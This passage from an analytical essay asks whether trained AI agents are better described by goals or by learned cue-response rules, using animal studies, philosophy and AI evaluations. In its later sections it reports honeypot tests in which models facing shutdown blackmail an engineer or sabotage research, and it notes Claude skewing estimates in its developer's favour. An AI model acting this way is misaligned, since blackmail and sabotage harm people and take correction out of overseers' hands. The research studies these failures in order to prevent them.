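The number of repetitions does not reliably predict which description will hold. Bouton and colleagues trained rats to press only while a 30-second tone was on. Even after 66 sessions, with over 1,000 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less once they disliked the pellets. In experiments without a tone, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to form a habit. The difference depended on how predictable the food was. When every tone brought at least one pellet, the rats formed a habit, but when only half the tones did, their pressing still depended on the value of the pellets. Bouton's explanation is that animals stop attending to what they are doing when the reward is certain. A change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can also make habitual behaviour depend on its outcome again.

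In laboratory studies, extra training has mostly failed to produce habits in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments in which longer training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation. Some participants in such studies keep responding for a reward that has supposedly lost its value, but they may still want it. Several studies devalued a snack by letting people eat as much of it as they could, and someone who is full may still want to earn snacks for later. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, instead made one of the rewards cost participants money, and far fewer people appeared to act out of habit. Those who did were more often people for whom the devaluation had not fully worked, or who had misunderstood the instructions.

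A similar problem arises with rats. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Eight rats became ill immediately after drinking it, and eight became ill six hours later, too late for them to associate the illness with the drink. In a test without sugar water the next day, the first group did the second action less than the other group did, but did the first action just as much. On the usual reading, the first action was a habit and the second was not. But in another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar water again after being ill did the first action less too. Apparently the rats had to find out by tasting the drink that they no longer liked it.

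A failed devaluation test is therefore evidence of a habit only if the system has registered that the outcome has lost its value, which limits the test's use on trained networks. If the grid agent's parameters no longer change and its only input is the picture of the grid, it cannot learn that the yellow square has become harmful, so it would walk there under either description. A language model agent can read in its instructions that reaching the square now loses points. If it then stays away, its behaviour fits the goal description but not "walk towards yellow". However, that result would not reveal the mechanism. Schulz and Scheuber warn that a language model given a psychological test may respond as its training text would lead one to expect, without any process like the human one, and much of that text is about people who avoid losses.

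### Mistakes

A system that makes mistakes seems better described by rules than by goals. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, argues that the intentional stance cannot account for ordinary errors because it treats the system as ideally rational. Suppose an astronaut sets the controls wrongly and sends the craft into a spin. Perhaps the computer was down and he miscalculated the setting by hand, or perhaps he saw an asteroid through the window but forgot to allow for its gravity. Both explanations are normal, but an ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its other beliefs, so it could make neither mistake.

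Dennett wrote that when a prediction fails, people first suspect that the agent missed some information or wanted something else. Stich replies with the example of a boy who gives the wrong change at a lemonade stand. People first assume that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or is trying to cheat the customer out of two cents.

Stich finds two answers in Dennett's writings. In some places Dennett accepts that the intentional stance can't predict lapses. He grants that people do predict them, for instance that a chess player will forget about a knight once the queen moves, but he regards these predictions as loose generalisations about human weakness. If anyone supported them rigorously, they would become predictions from the design stance or the physical stance. Elsewhere he seems willing to let people correct the ideal of rationality with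 what they have learned about one another. Stich would drop the ideal. He thinks people predict others by imagining themselves in the same position, with their own familiar failings. In his view, this is why people easily understand a slip in arithmetic but are baffled by a safety officer who sees the red light and remembers the evacuation plan, yet never thinks of evacuating.

Dennett's first answer more or less leaves the prediction of errors to feature-response rules, such as "When the queen moves, he forgets the knight." Such rules can be very exact. Suppose the boy at the lemonade stand subtracts column by column and always takes the smaller digit from the larger. For 52 − 38 he will get 26 instead of 14. The rule predicts the number he will write down, whereas "he wants to give the right change but is bad at sums" predicts only that it may be wrong.

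The grid agent that pushes against a wall is another example. The four rules predict every push. The formula from "Agents and Devices" treats errors as random, so with an error rate of 10%, it gives the agent a 5% chance of pushing right at any one step and about a one in 10 trillion chance of doing so ten times in a row. Combining the goal with random errors therefore predicts this behavior far worse than the rules do. But repeated failure doesn't prove that the agent has no goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that failure may reflect limited capability. An agent that wants yellow but cannot detect walls would push just as persistently.

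Feature-response rules predict errors better than a goal does when the errors depend on a recognisable feature, but they seldom replace the goal. The rule about the knight predicts what the player will overlook, but not which move he will make. To predict the move, an observer still has to work out what someone who wants to win but has forgotten the knight would do. The boy's subtraction rule stops applying if a customer lends him a calculator, while the assumption that he wants to give the right change implies that he will use it. For both the player and the boy, a goal combined with a short list of specific errors predicts more than either part alone.

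Stich also explains why such errors should be expected. Dennett suggested that evolution makes animals largely rational, but Stich answers that natural selection favours useful beliefs over true ones. An animal that falls ill after one meal may do well to avoid every food that looks similar, even though most are harmless. People also take ways of reasoning that usually give the right answer in familiar surroundings and apply them where they don't work. Training can produce policies with the same weakness. For example, the grid agent's four rules work perfectly on open grids but fail once the agent reaches a wall.

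### Shah's objection to relying on the stance

If errors are most likely in novel situations, an observer needs some reason to expect a description to hold there. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) recommends that AI researchers ask how well the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour, rather than whether the system really is an agent. In a comment on the essay, Rohin Shah largely agreed with this as an account of what people mean by "agent". But he thought the essay understated how far the intentional stance falls short of what AI alignment needs, which is a way to make AI systems do what people intend.

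Shah's reason is that people who warn about AI risk predict that an AI system will one day act in a way it never has before, with consequences as serious as human extinction. They usually explain this by saying that the system will be pursuing the wrong goal. If having a goal only means that the intentional stance reliably predicts the system's behaviour, this explanation is incomplete. The stance may have worked in every situation so far, but none of those situations involved human extinction. Shah thinks the reason to expect it to work in one that does has to come from somewhere else, such as the mechanisms inside the system, trends observed across many systems or the inductive biases of training.

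jbkjr replied that one could require an intentional-stance model to predict behaviour in new kinds of situation as well. Building such a model would take further assumptions about how the system works, but these would explain why the stance succeeds without replacing it as the meaning of "agent". Shah agreed with that. The two positions are compatible, because jbkjr was defending a definition and Shah was asking for evidence.

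Shah's objection applies equally to learned responses. Someone who argues that an AI system is safe because it has only harmless habits is also predicting what it will do in situations that nobody has observed. Those habits may have described its behaviour perfectly so far, just as the four rules described the grid agent's. In an essay, jbkjr notes that the design stance has a similar limit, since understanding how a computer is designed doesn't tell anyone what it will do when submerged in liquid helium.

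Some of the missing evidence about the grid agent would be easy to get. If the picture it receives doesn't show walls, the agent cannot plan a route around them, whatever its goal. If the picture shows walls but no training grid had any, training never rewarded the agent for responding to them, and its 600 correct moves are no reason to expect the eight-step detour.

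## How well goals inferred from behaviour predict new situations

An agent that wants to reach the yellow square will go round a wall only if it can detect the wall and expects it to block the way. To predict what the agent will do, an observer must infer both its goal and its beliefs from its past behaviour alone.

### A known goal and unknown beliefs

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer can infer from an AI system's past behaviour about its decisions in a new environment. They make three assumptions that favour the observer. First, the observer knows the system's goal, a utility between 0 and 1 that appears in the data. Second, the system always takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model, a set of beliefs about what causes what. Third, in training, the world model gives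 the right probability for every outcome of every decision. The world model may be only a way of describing the system's behaviour, so the network need not contain anything resembling one.

Bellot and colleagues consider a system whose environment changes after training, where the system has information about the change. They call the system weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one of its possible decisions, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. When there are only two possible decisions, the definitions are equivalent.

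In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, and its goal is for the treatment to work as often as possible. The patient's blood pressure, which is at level 0 or level 1, also affects the result. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can tell them apart. In training, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so anyone who knows the goal can predict that the system will prescribe B. A hospital then wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1.

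The table lists which treatments work for each type of patient according to two possible world models, first in training and then with the second drug.

| Patient type | Level in training | Works in training | Works with the drug, model 1 | Works with the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 0 | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | B | A |

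Both models give the same percentages for everything that happens in training. With the drug, however, A works for 20% of patients and B for 80% in model 1, while A works for 80% and B for 40% in model 2. A system with model 1 would therefore prescribe B, and one with model 2 would prescribe A. An observer who knows the system's goal and has watched it for years cannot tell which treatment it will prescribe.

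Bellot and colleagues measure this uncertainty with the preference gap, the difference in expected utility between two decisions according to the system's own world model. Types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients, are at level 1 anyway, so the drug changes nothing for them. B works for all of them and A for half. Nobody has seen the other 60% at level 1. In the worst case for B, it works for none of those patients and A works for all of them, which makes the gap 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. In the worst case for A, the gap is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. The observer could rule out one treatment only if the other's worst-case gap were above zero, so neither can be ruled out. Both gaps are still above −1, the lowest conceivable value, so the system's behaviour provides some information.

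### When an observer can rule out a decision

Theorem 1 gives the general condition. Let z be the value that the change imposes, such as blood pressure at level 1, and let c be whatever the system observes before it decides. For training cases where the system takes decision d, let m be the probability that c and z both hold, u the average utility when they do, and n the probability that z does not hold. Let m′, u′ and n′ be the same quantities for a decision d′. The observer can rule out d′ if and only if some other decision d satisfies

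um / (m + n) > (u′m′ + n′) / (m′ + n′).

The left side is the lowest expected utility that d could have in the new environment, given the training data. It treats every training case without z as one where d would have achieved nothing if z had held. The right side is the highest expected utility that d′ could have, treating all such cases as complete successes. The observer can therefore rule out a decision only if its best case is worse than another decision's worst case. If no pair of decisions meets this condition, some world models that fit the training data favour opposite decisions, so a cleverer analysis of the same data wouldn't help.

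In the medical example, the system observes nothing about a patient before it decides, so c drops out and both denominators equal 1. Suppose z has the same probability p under either decision and, given z, d succeeds with probability a and d′ with probability b. The condition then becomes pa > pb + (1 − p), or p > 1/(1 + a − b). Since B works for everyone at level 1 and A for half of them, a is 1 and b is ½. An observer could predict B if more than two thirds of training patients had been at level 1, but only 40% were. Even if B had worked for all of those patients and A for none, predicting B would have required more than half of the training patients to be at level 1.

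As p falls towards zero, the worst-case gaps approach −1. The wall across the grid is an extreme case, because none of the 600 arrangements contains a wall.

### Weaker assumptions and better evidence

Prediction is hardest when the system has learned that something has changed but not how. Bellot and colleagues prove that, in this case, no amount of behaviour observed in training can rule out any decision. Data from the new environment may help a little. If the system learns that 90% of a group of older patients are at level 1, the lower limit on the worst-case gap is about −0.55 for B but still −1 for A. Training in more environments also narrows the range. For example, if a change will fix both blood pressure and diet, it helps to have trained the system with only blood pressure fixed.

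Bellot and colleagues also relax the assumption that the observer knows the goal exactly. Suppose the system pursues its own notion of health, and a patient who is well by the official measure is also well by the system's notion with at least 90% probability. The worst-case gaps are then no lower than −0.64 for B and −0.82 for A. Uncertainty about beliefs alone lowered the gap for A to −0.8, so uncertainty about the goal lowers it by at most another 0.02. If the observer doesn't know how the two measures of health are related, the limit is −1 for both treatments.

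These are worst cases over all world models that fit, including contrived ones. According to model 2, A works for every patient whose blood pressure the drug changes, and B for none of them. Training may make such a model very unlikely. If the observer could assume that the system expects level 1 to have the same effect whether it is natural or due to the drug, the observer could predict B from the patients who were at level 1 in training. Bellot and colleagues show that even milder assumptions about hidden causes narrow the range. But these are assumptions about the system's beliefs, and its behaviour in training cannot confirm them. Shah raised this problem when he asked why the intentional stance should keep working in circumstances unlike any before.

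A feature-response description such as "prescribe B" avoids the uncertainty only by assuming more. It fits what the system did in training and implies that the system will also prescribe B to patients on the second drug. That prediction will be wrong if the system takes the drug into account and has a world model like model 2.

The goal can also be uncertain when the system's beliefs are accurate. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that answers questions about the weather and receives feedback from its developers. The system might aim to report what it believes, or to give answers the developers will judge to be true. Both aims lead to the same answers as long as the feedback is correct, but they may lead to different answers if a wind gauge jams and the developers keep trusting it. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training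 method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if the training feedback is perfect.

### Predicting pedestrians from beliefs and desires

Worst cases don't show how accurate such predictions are on average. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, tested whether a neural network predicts behaviour better when it must first infer beliefs and desires. They simulated pedestrians who walk between 24 destinations in six categories, such as places to eat or study. Every destination is open, but a pedestrian may falsely believe that up to five are closed. On each trip, the pedestrian picks a category according to its fixed preferences, then takes a nearly shortest route to a destination in that category that it believes is open. The training data consisted of 2,040 trips by 15 pedestrians, with eight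 patterns of belief.

To predict a destination, the network receives ten of the pedestrian's earlier trips, five recent trips and the current trip so far. Recent trips can reveal a false belief, because a pedestrian who suddenly stops visiting a favourite café may wrongly think it has closed. The network turns the earlier and recent trips into 48 numbers, one for desire and one for belief for each of the 24 destinations. These numbers and an encoding of the current trip form a bottleneck, because the part that predicts the destination receives nothing else. During training, the simulator supplies the correct beliefs and desires as labels.

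The most informative comparison is with a network that had the same trips and labels but no bottleneck, so it could use anything it had extracted from the trips to make its prediction. Doering and colleagues also trained one network without the labels and another that received only the current trip. Their last comparison was with Bayesian inverse planning, which combines how often the pedestrian has visited each destination with a hand-written assumption that the pedestrian takes a nearly shortest route. The table gives the percentage of trips for which each predictor's first choice was correct, on two patterns of belief absent from training.

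| Predictor | Known pedestrians, half the path | Known pedestrians, full path | New pedestrians, half the path | New pedestrians, full path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current trip only | 25.83 | 42.50 | 27.50 | 43.82 |
| Earlier and recent trips too | 26.32 | 41.25 | 28.26 | 41.53 |
| The same trips, with labels | 28.47 | 43.61 | 28.82 | 44.86 |
| The same trips and labels, with bottleneck | 34.38 | 51.87 | 37.99 | 55.90 |
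| Bayesian inverse planning | 33.96 | 94.38 | 39.79 | 94.17 |

When the networks were given half of a pedestrian's path, the bottleneck raised their accuracy at predicting the destination by about 6 percentage points for known pedestrians and 9 for new ones, making them about as accurate as inverse planning. With the full path, it raised accuracy from 43.61% to 51.87% for known pedestrians and from 44.86% to 55.90% for new ones. The half-path figures are a better test of prediction, because in the full path the pedestrian has already arrived and the destination is the last point in the input. Inverse planning gets about 94% right with the full path, but the networks often get the destination wrong because they average over all the points.

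This advantage depends on the details of training. In another set of runs with five random seeds, the network without the bottleneck did better on average, by 25.3% to 19.6%, on patterns of belief that had occurred in training. Doering and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck's main benefit is that people can edit the beliefs and desires, not that it always predicts best.

### Editing a belief or a desire

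Editing works well for desires. Doering and colleagues replaced a pedestrian's inferred desires with an equal desire for each place in another category, such as places to eat, and left everything else unchanged. For known pedestrians halfway along the path, this raised the predicted probability of a destination in that category by an average of 34 percentage points. A less extreme edit, based on the average desires the network had inferred for such trips, raised it by about 15 points.

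Edits to beliefs had little effect on the network's predictions. When Doering and colleagues marked a pedestrian's actual destination as closed, the predicted probability of that destination fell by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for known pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. It should have fallen to zero, because a simulated pedestrian never sets out for a place it believes is closed. The network also did poorly in a stricter test, where the simulator gave a pedestrian the edited belief or desire and let it choose again. The network's top prediction matched the pedestrian's choice in 6% to 22% of cases, depending on the type of edit and how common false beliefs were. Guessing among 24 destinations would match about 4% of the time.

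The network was also poor at detecting false beliefs. It correctly classified 76.1% of destinations as believed open or believed closed, but answering "open" every time would have been correct for about 86%. A fairer measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of destinations believed closed that the network identifies with the share of its "closed" answers that are correct. The network scored 33.3%, compared with zero for always answering "open" and about 24% for always answering "closed". Results improved when false beliefs were more common in the training data. Removing beliefs from the bottleneck changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on familiar patterns of belief, while removing desires reduced it substantially.

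The experiment's main limitation is that Doering and colleagues built the pedestrians from beliefs and desires. A predictor designed to represent both, and given correct labels to learn them from, has the right structure for the task before training starts. Its success doesn't show that trained networks have this structure, or that assuming they do would help predict their behaviour. A goal reductionist could add that the 24 desire numbers just summarise a pedestrian's choices, since they are the probabilities that it picks each destination when it believes all of them are open.

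### Learning to predict agents without labels

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, had earlier trained a predictor called ToMnet. It condenses an agent's behaviour in a few small grid worlds into a list of numbers and predicts what the agent will do in another grid. In one experiment, they trained ToMnet on 120 agents that were themselves neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and tested it on 120 others. The agents preferred different objects, and some could see their surroundings or remember earlier steps while others could not. ToMnet's numbers reflected these differences, although it was trained without labels for them.

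The experimenters also discovered from the numbers that agents that could see but not remember fell into two groups, those that explored by following walls on the right and those that followed walls on the left. ToMnet had therefore learned to predict an agent's behaviour from a fixed habit as well as from a preferred object, without describing either in words.

Rabinowitz and colleagues then tested whether ToMnet could predict behaviour based on a false belief. An agent saw its preferred object but had to visit another square before returning for it. Sometimes the objects swapped places in the meantime. If the agent couldn't see the swap, it headed back to where the object had been. ToMnet predicted this, even though its input showed the swap. Its predictions were similar when its training had included no swaps, but it slightly overestimated how much distant swaps would affect the agents'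 next steps. Rabinowitz and colleagues added labels for beliefs only in a later experiment, so that ToMnet could also indicate where an agent thought the objects were.

An observer can predict trained networks fairly well without first deciding whether they have goals. But ToMnet was tested on agents from the same kinds of training as those it had learned from, so it had evidence about how such agents apply what they have learned to new situations. Someone who has watched only one agent lacks this evidence.

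### Goals and similarity in new mazes

A direct comparison would predict a trained network's behaviour in new situations in two ways, from its apparent goal and from each situation's similarity to those in training, and test the network where the predictions differ. Searches of preprints found no study from 2025 or 2026 that does this. In the closest study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. They then trained some of the agents on a second object. In the test mazes, each agent could go to either of two objects, drawn from a set of 24 that included colours and shapes that had never been goals.

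The 24 objects form 276 possible pairs. For an agent trained only on the red cross, "it wants the red cross" predicts a choice in the 23 pairs that include one and nothing in the other 253. The agents still chose fairly consistently. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and predicted that the agent would more often choose the object with the higher score. These predictions were correct for 89.73% of the remaining pairs. So 24 scores summarise most of an agent's choices, as one would expect if it had stable preferences. However, the remaining pairs were new combinations of objects that also appeared in the pairs used for fitting, so the test did not cover objects that the observer had never seen the agent face.

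Brown and Young used the similarity between objects to predict an agent's preferences from its training alone. In their model, training on one object also raises the value of others, depending on how similar their features are. They estimated which features count as similar from the behaviour of many agents. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and features of the first training object often kept their value after training on the second. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained on one object, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained on two.

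Similarity to the training objects largely explained which objects an agent preferred, so the similarity and goal explanations were compatible here. The model adds up the values of an object's features to get the object's value, so someone who thinks in terms of learned responses could accept it too. But it predicts only which object the agent will reach, not the route through the maze, and the grid agent's four rules and its goal gave different predictions about the route.

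## How consistently language model agents behave across contexts

Brown and Young's agents were consistent enough for 24 scores to predict most of their choices. If an agent went for one object in one maze and another in the next, a summary of its behaviour would have to cover each maze separately, and naming a goal would be no shorter than listing the responses. A goal reductionist may therefore hold that goal attribution is useful only where behaviour is coherent, meaning that a single fixed goal fits it across many contexts.

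However, people use "coherent" for several properties, and a system can have some without the others. The table applies a test for each property to an agent that heads for a yellow square and to the four rules that send it towards yellow.

| What stays the same | Test | Do the four rules pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, when something irrelevant changes | Rotate the grid | Yes, yellow still lies in some direction |
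| The result, when the usual steps are blocked | Put up a wall | No, they push against it |
| Choices, when the wording changes | Call the target "the gold tile" | Only if "gold" triggers them too |
| The aim, in another kind of task | Ask for written directions to yellow | No, they only produce steps |
| Behaviour, when nothing changes | Run the same grid again | Yes, they always give the same move |

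Getting around obstacles and pursuing the same aim in other tasks are better evidence of a goal than other kinds of behavior, because simple rules don't explain them. Variation between runs can wrongly suggest that an agent has no goal. If the agent varies only among equally short routes, a goal explains its behavior better than the rules do.

### A program that only plays chess

A chess program has no goals outside chess, yet it was Dennett's main example of a machine that people predict best by attributing goals to it. They can expect it to find a good move without knowing how it would handle any other task. Goal attribution therefore can't require a system to behave coherently in every situation.

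Attributing a goal to a system is most useful when the goal summarizes many different responses, rather than one simple response repeated in many contexts. A thermostat can meet any number of temperatures, but its rule is about as simple as its goal because it only switches the heating on or off. In chess, each side has 20 possible first moves, so 400 positions can arise after one move each, and the number soon exceeds anything an observer could list. The statement "it wants to win" covers moves as different as a queen sacrifice in one of these positions and an ordinary pawn move in another.

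Many contexts within one domain are therefore enough to attribute a goal, as long as they call for different actions and the goal is used only to predict behavior in that domain. The chess program's record, for example, is no reason to think that it would stop somebody from unplugging it, because nothing on the board represents the plug.

Chess has clear boundaries as a domain, but a language model accepts any text. The same model may write code, answer letters and navigate a grid, so an observer can't tell in advance which of these tasks count as one domain.

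### A useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues tested several kinds of coherence in one agent, GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. They instructed it to reach the goal square on a grid in as few steps as possible. At each turn, it received the whole grid as text, with a letter or symbol for each square, and chose one step. The 300 grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like, and the agent navigated each one ten times.

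The agent's moves were always on a shortest route on open grids, but only 66.6% were in the mazes. The four rules would also get a perfect score on the open grids. In a maze without loops, only one move is right at each square, and the agent did far better than the 25% it would get by guessing. Arghal and colleagues compared its moves with the best route, but not with a rule such as "step towards the goal unless a wall is in the way", which would also get many of those moves right.

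The researchers then reflected or rotated each grid, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to how often the agent succeeded or how many of its moves were optimal. This result rules out a crude habit such as "go right and down", but we would expect it whether the agent was pursuing the goal or following the four rules.

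The more telling tests included a set of grids where a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to collect a key first. The agent collected the key and reached the goal in every run, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. Someone could have predicted this by assuming either that the agent wanted to reach the goal square or that it followed the rule "go to the key, then the door, then the goal", since the instructions explained that it had to fetch the key if a door was in the way.

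Arghal and colleagues then removed the door and left the key. An agent pursuing the goal would now ignore the key, while one following the rule would fetch it every time. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs, so the goal predicted its behaviour much better than the rule did, but it doesn't explain those runs. About 3% of the agent's moves were suboptimal, and 75% of these went towards the key. Some would have done so by chance, since a stray step often brings the agent closer to any given square.

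In a third set of grids, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The goal gives the agent no reason to prefer either route, but a learned attraction to keys would draw it to the one with the key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It also often took a different route from the one it took on an otherwise identical grid without a key. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without, a difference small enough to be chance.

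Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. The instructions may have contributed, because they discussed keys and doors even when the grid had no door. Either way, the agent is best described by a goal plus one feature-response rule. It heads for the goal square but veers slightly toward a key when one is in view. Someone who relied on the goal alone would predict most of its moves but not the detours.

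The agent had more trouble when it could see only squares within three steps and those it had already uncovered. It retraced its steps, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model of late 2025, also backtracked and revisited dead ends. The task was otherwise the same, so an observer who had watched only the fully visible grids would have predicted far better play.

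### What the model represents about the grid

A move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on the grid as the model represents it. To check this, Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from that activity what each square contained. The probe got about 70% of squares right. On average it placed the agent and the goal less than two steps from their true positions, even on the largest grids, but it often missed walls.

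Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the decoded one. They conclude that many failures came from the agent's imprecise picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness. If so, a goal combined with imperfect beliefs describes the agent better than a goal combined with random errors.

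The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. At every grid size, the real grid predicted the agent's moves better than the decoded map did. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87% were right on the real grid, depending on its size, so the probe probably introduced many of the map's errors. Two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so a mistaken move will quite often fit a slightly wrong map by chance. The map also isn't evidence for a goal over rules, because a model following the rule "step towards the goal" has to represent where the goal is, just as a model that plans does.

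Information about later moves would be better evidence, since the four rules don't use it. A second probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. Before the model reasoned, the probe predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time and all of the first five correctly 7.3% of the time. After the model reasoned, the probe did better on the first move (66.5%) but worse on sequences of five or more. Random guessing would get five in a row right only 0.1% of the time, but a probe that detected only the general direction of travel would also beat that, because routes often repeat the same step.

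Finally, Arghal and colleagues copied internal activity into one run from another in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and replacing the activity in any one of the three layers they tested never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts. Replacing it in all layers at once always changed the move, but that is almost the same as showing the model a different grid. The probes detected the information inside the model, but the experiment did not show where, or whether, the model uses it.

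### Ability and effort

The hidden-map failures could mean that the model lacked the ability or that it did not fully use it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by measuring how fully a model uses its abilities towards a given goal. Suppose a task has two independent parts, and a model gets each part right 90% of the time when tested on it alone. If the model used both abilities fully, it would complete the whole task 81% of the time. If it completes only 60%, lack of skill at the parts doesn't explain the 21-point shortfall.

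Everitt and colleagues measured goal-directedness on four tasks and found that most models were not fully goal-directed. A model's goal-directedness score differed from its task performance and was fairly stable across tasks. An observer who took the assigned goal at face value would have predicted no shortfall. If the observer thought in terms of learned cues instead, they would have expected a shortfall whenever a task combined familiar skills in an unfamiliar way, but they would also have expected it to vary from task to task with what the training covered. The stability of the scores suggests something general about each model, which an observer could add to a goal description as a single number for effort. However, combining skills may be a separate skill, and a model that lacks it would get the same low score as one that isn't trying.

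### Consistent answers

Language models can also be asked which of two outcomes they prefer. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single utility function fits such choices over a wide range of scenarios. As with the ranking of the grid's 25 squares, a single function fits well only if the choices seldom form a circle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three outcomes are circles, so a model that answered at random would form circles in a quarter of all triples.

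Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more coherent preferences, which they interpret as the emergence of value systems. But this coherence doesn't settle their opening question of whether models merely parrot opinions or have values that shape their decisions. A model could learn thousands of separate opinions from human writing, and if those opinions mostly agree with one another, its answers would fit a utility function even if no single value produced them. The difference should show when the wording changes or the model has to act. If a model values an outcome, that value should still guide it as a coding agent when its work affects that outcome, whereas a learned opinion may appear only when somebody asks for it.

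Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about the granularity of goals also applies here. A model that ranks "a cure for malaria" above "a cure for baldness" may reverse its choice when each description includes who pays.

A small change of wording can change a model's answer even when the question stays the same. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, reports that Anthropic's model Claude gave lower estimates of the chance that the AI investment bubble would burst when users mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic. Mentioning Google or OpenAI did not have this effect. One can describe this as Claude favouring its developer, or as Claude responding to one name in one kind of question. The first description also predicts that Claude would review Anthropic's products more kindly and its rivals' products more harshly, so it is more likely to be wrong but more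 useful if true.

### Errors that differ from run to run

A language model usually gives varying answers to identical input, because the program that runs it picks each word partly at random. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether the failures of capable models will come from systematically pursuing the wrong goal or from nonsensical actions that further no goal. They split a model's error on a task into bias, the part that is the same in every run, and variance, the part that differs between runs. Error-incoherence is the fraction of the error that comes from variance.

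For numerical answers, the mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Suppose the right answer is 10 and four runs give 10, 14, 14 and 18. The squared errors are 0, 16, 16 and 64, which average 24. The mean answer is 14, so bias contributes 4² = 16 and variance contributes the remaining 8. The error-incoherence is the variance's share of the error, 8/24, or one third. If all four runs had given 14, it would be zero.

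Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting, on every task and for every leading model they measured. Whether larger models were more or less incoherent depended on the experiment, so they think scale alone is unlikely to eliminate incoherence.

Someone who attributed a single wrong goal to these models would have predicted the opposite, since an agent pursuing the wrong outcome should err in the same direction every time. Learned cues don't straightforwardly predict the result either, because a fixed rule gives the same wrong answer to the same input, so its errors are also pure bias. But the cue account can explain the trend if we consider that the model's own earlier output becomes part of its input during a long run. A chance difference near the start can then lead to quite different features in the later input.

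A system can have a goal even if its errors are incoherent. A darts player whose throws scatter evenly around the bullseye has no bias, so the errors are completely incoherent by this measure, but "aiming for the bullseye" is still the best description. Highly incoherent errors are evidence against a stable *wrong* goal. They also limit how well any description, whether based on a goal or a list of cues, can predict a single run.

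### Which training carries over

If training gives a model an aim, the aim should show in tasks unlike the ones used for training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using honeypots, which are invented scenarios that give a model a chance to do something seriously wrong. In one, an AI about to be shut down has found out that the engineer responsible is having an affair, and could use this for blackmail. Another gave the model a chance to sabotage research, and a third gave it a chance to frame someone for a crime.

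Training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training examples also included thoughtful reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues then used conversations in which the model advised a *user* facing an ethical dilemma. These conversations involved no tools and no temptation for the AI itself, yet they reduced misbehaviour as much as the largest set of scenarios had, using 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 85 million. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour.

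If the model had learned only a list of surface cues, training on almost identical scenarios should have worked best, and training on advice to users should have done little for an agent reading a company's email. The nearly opposite result is consistent with the advice having changed something that affects behaviour in both situations, much as thirst connects many causes with many responses. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

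Other results from the same work look more like responses to cues. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, although a model that aimed to avoid blackmail should behave the same under any name. Behaviour on the honeypots improved somewhat faster when training conversations included tools, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Someone who saw only the blackmail results would have attributed a more general aim to Sonnet 4.5 than it had.

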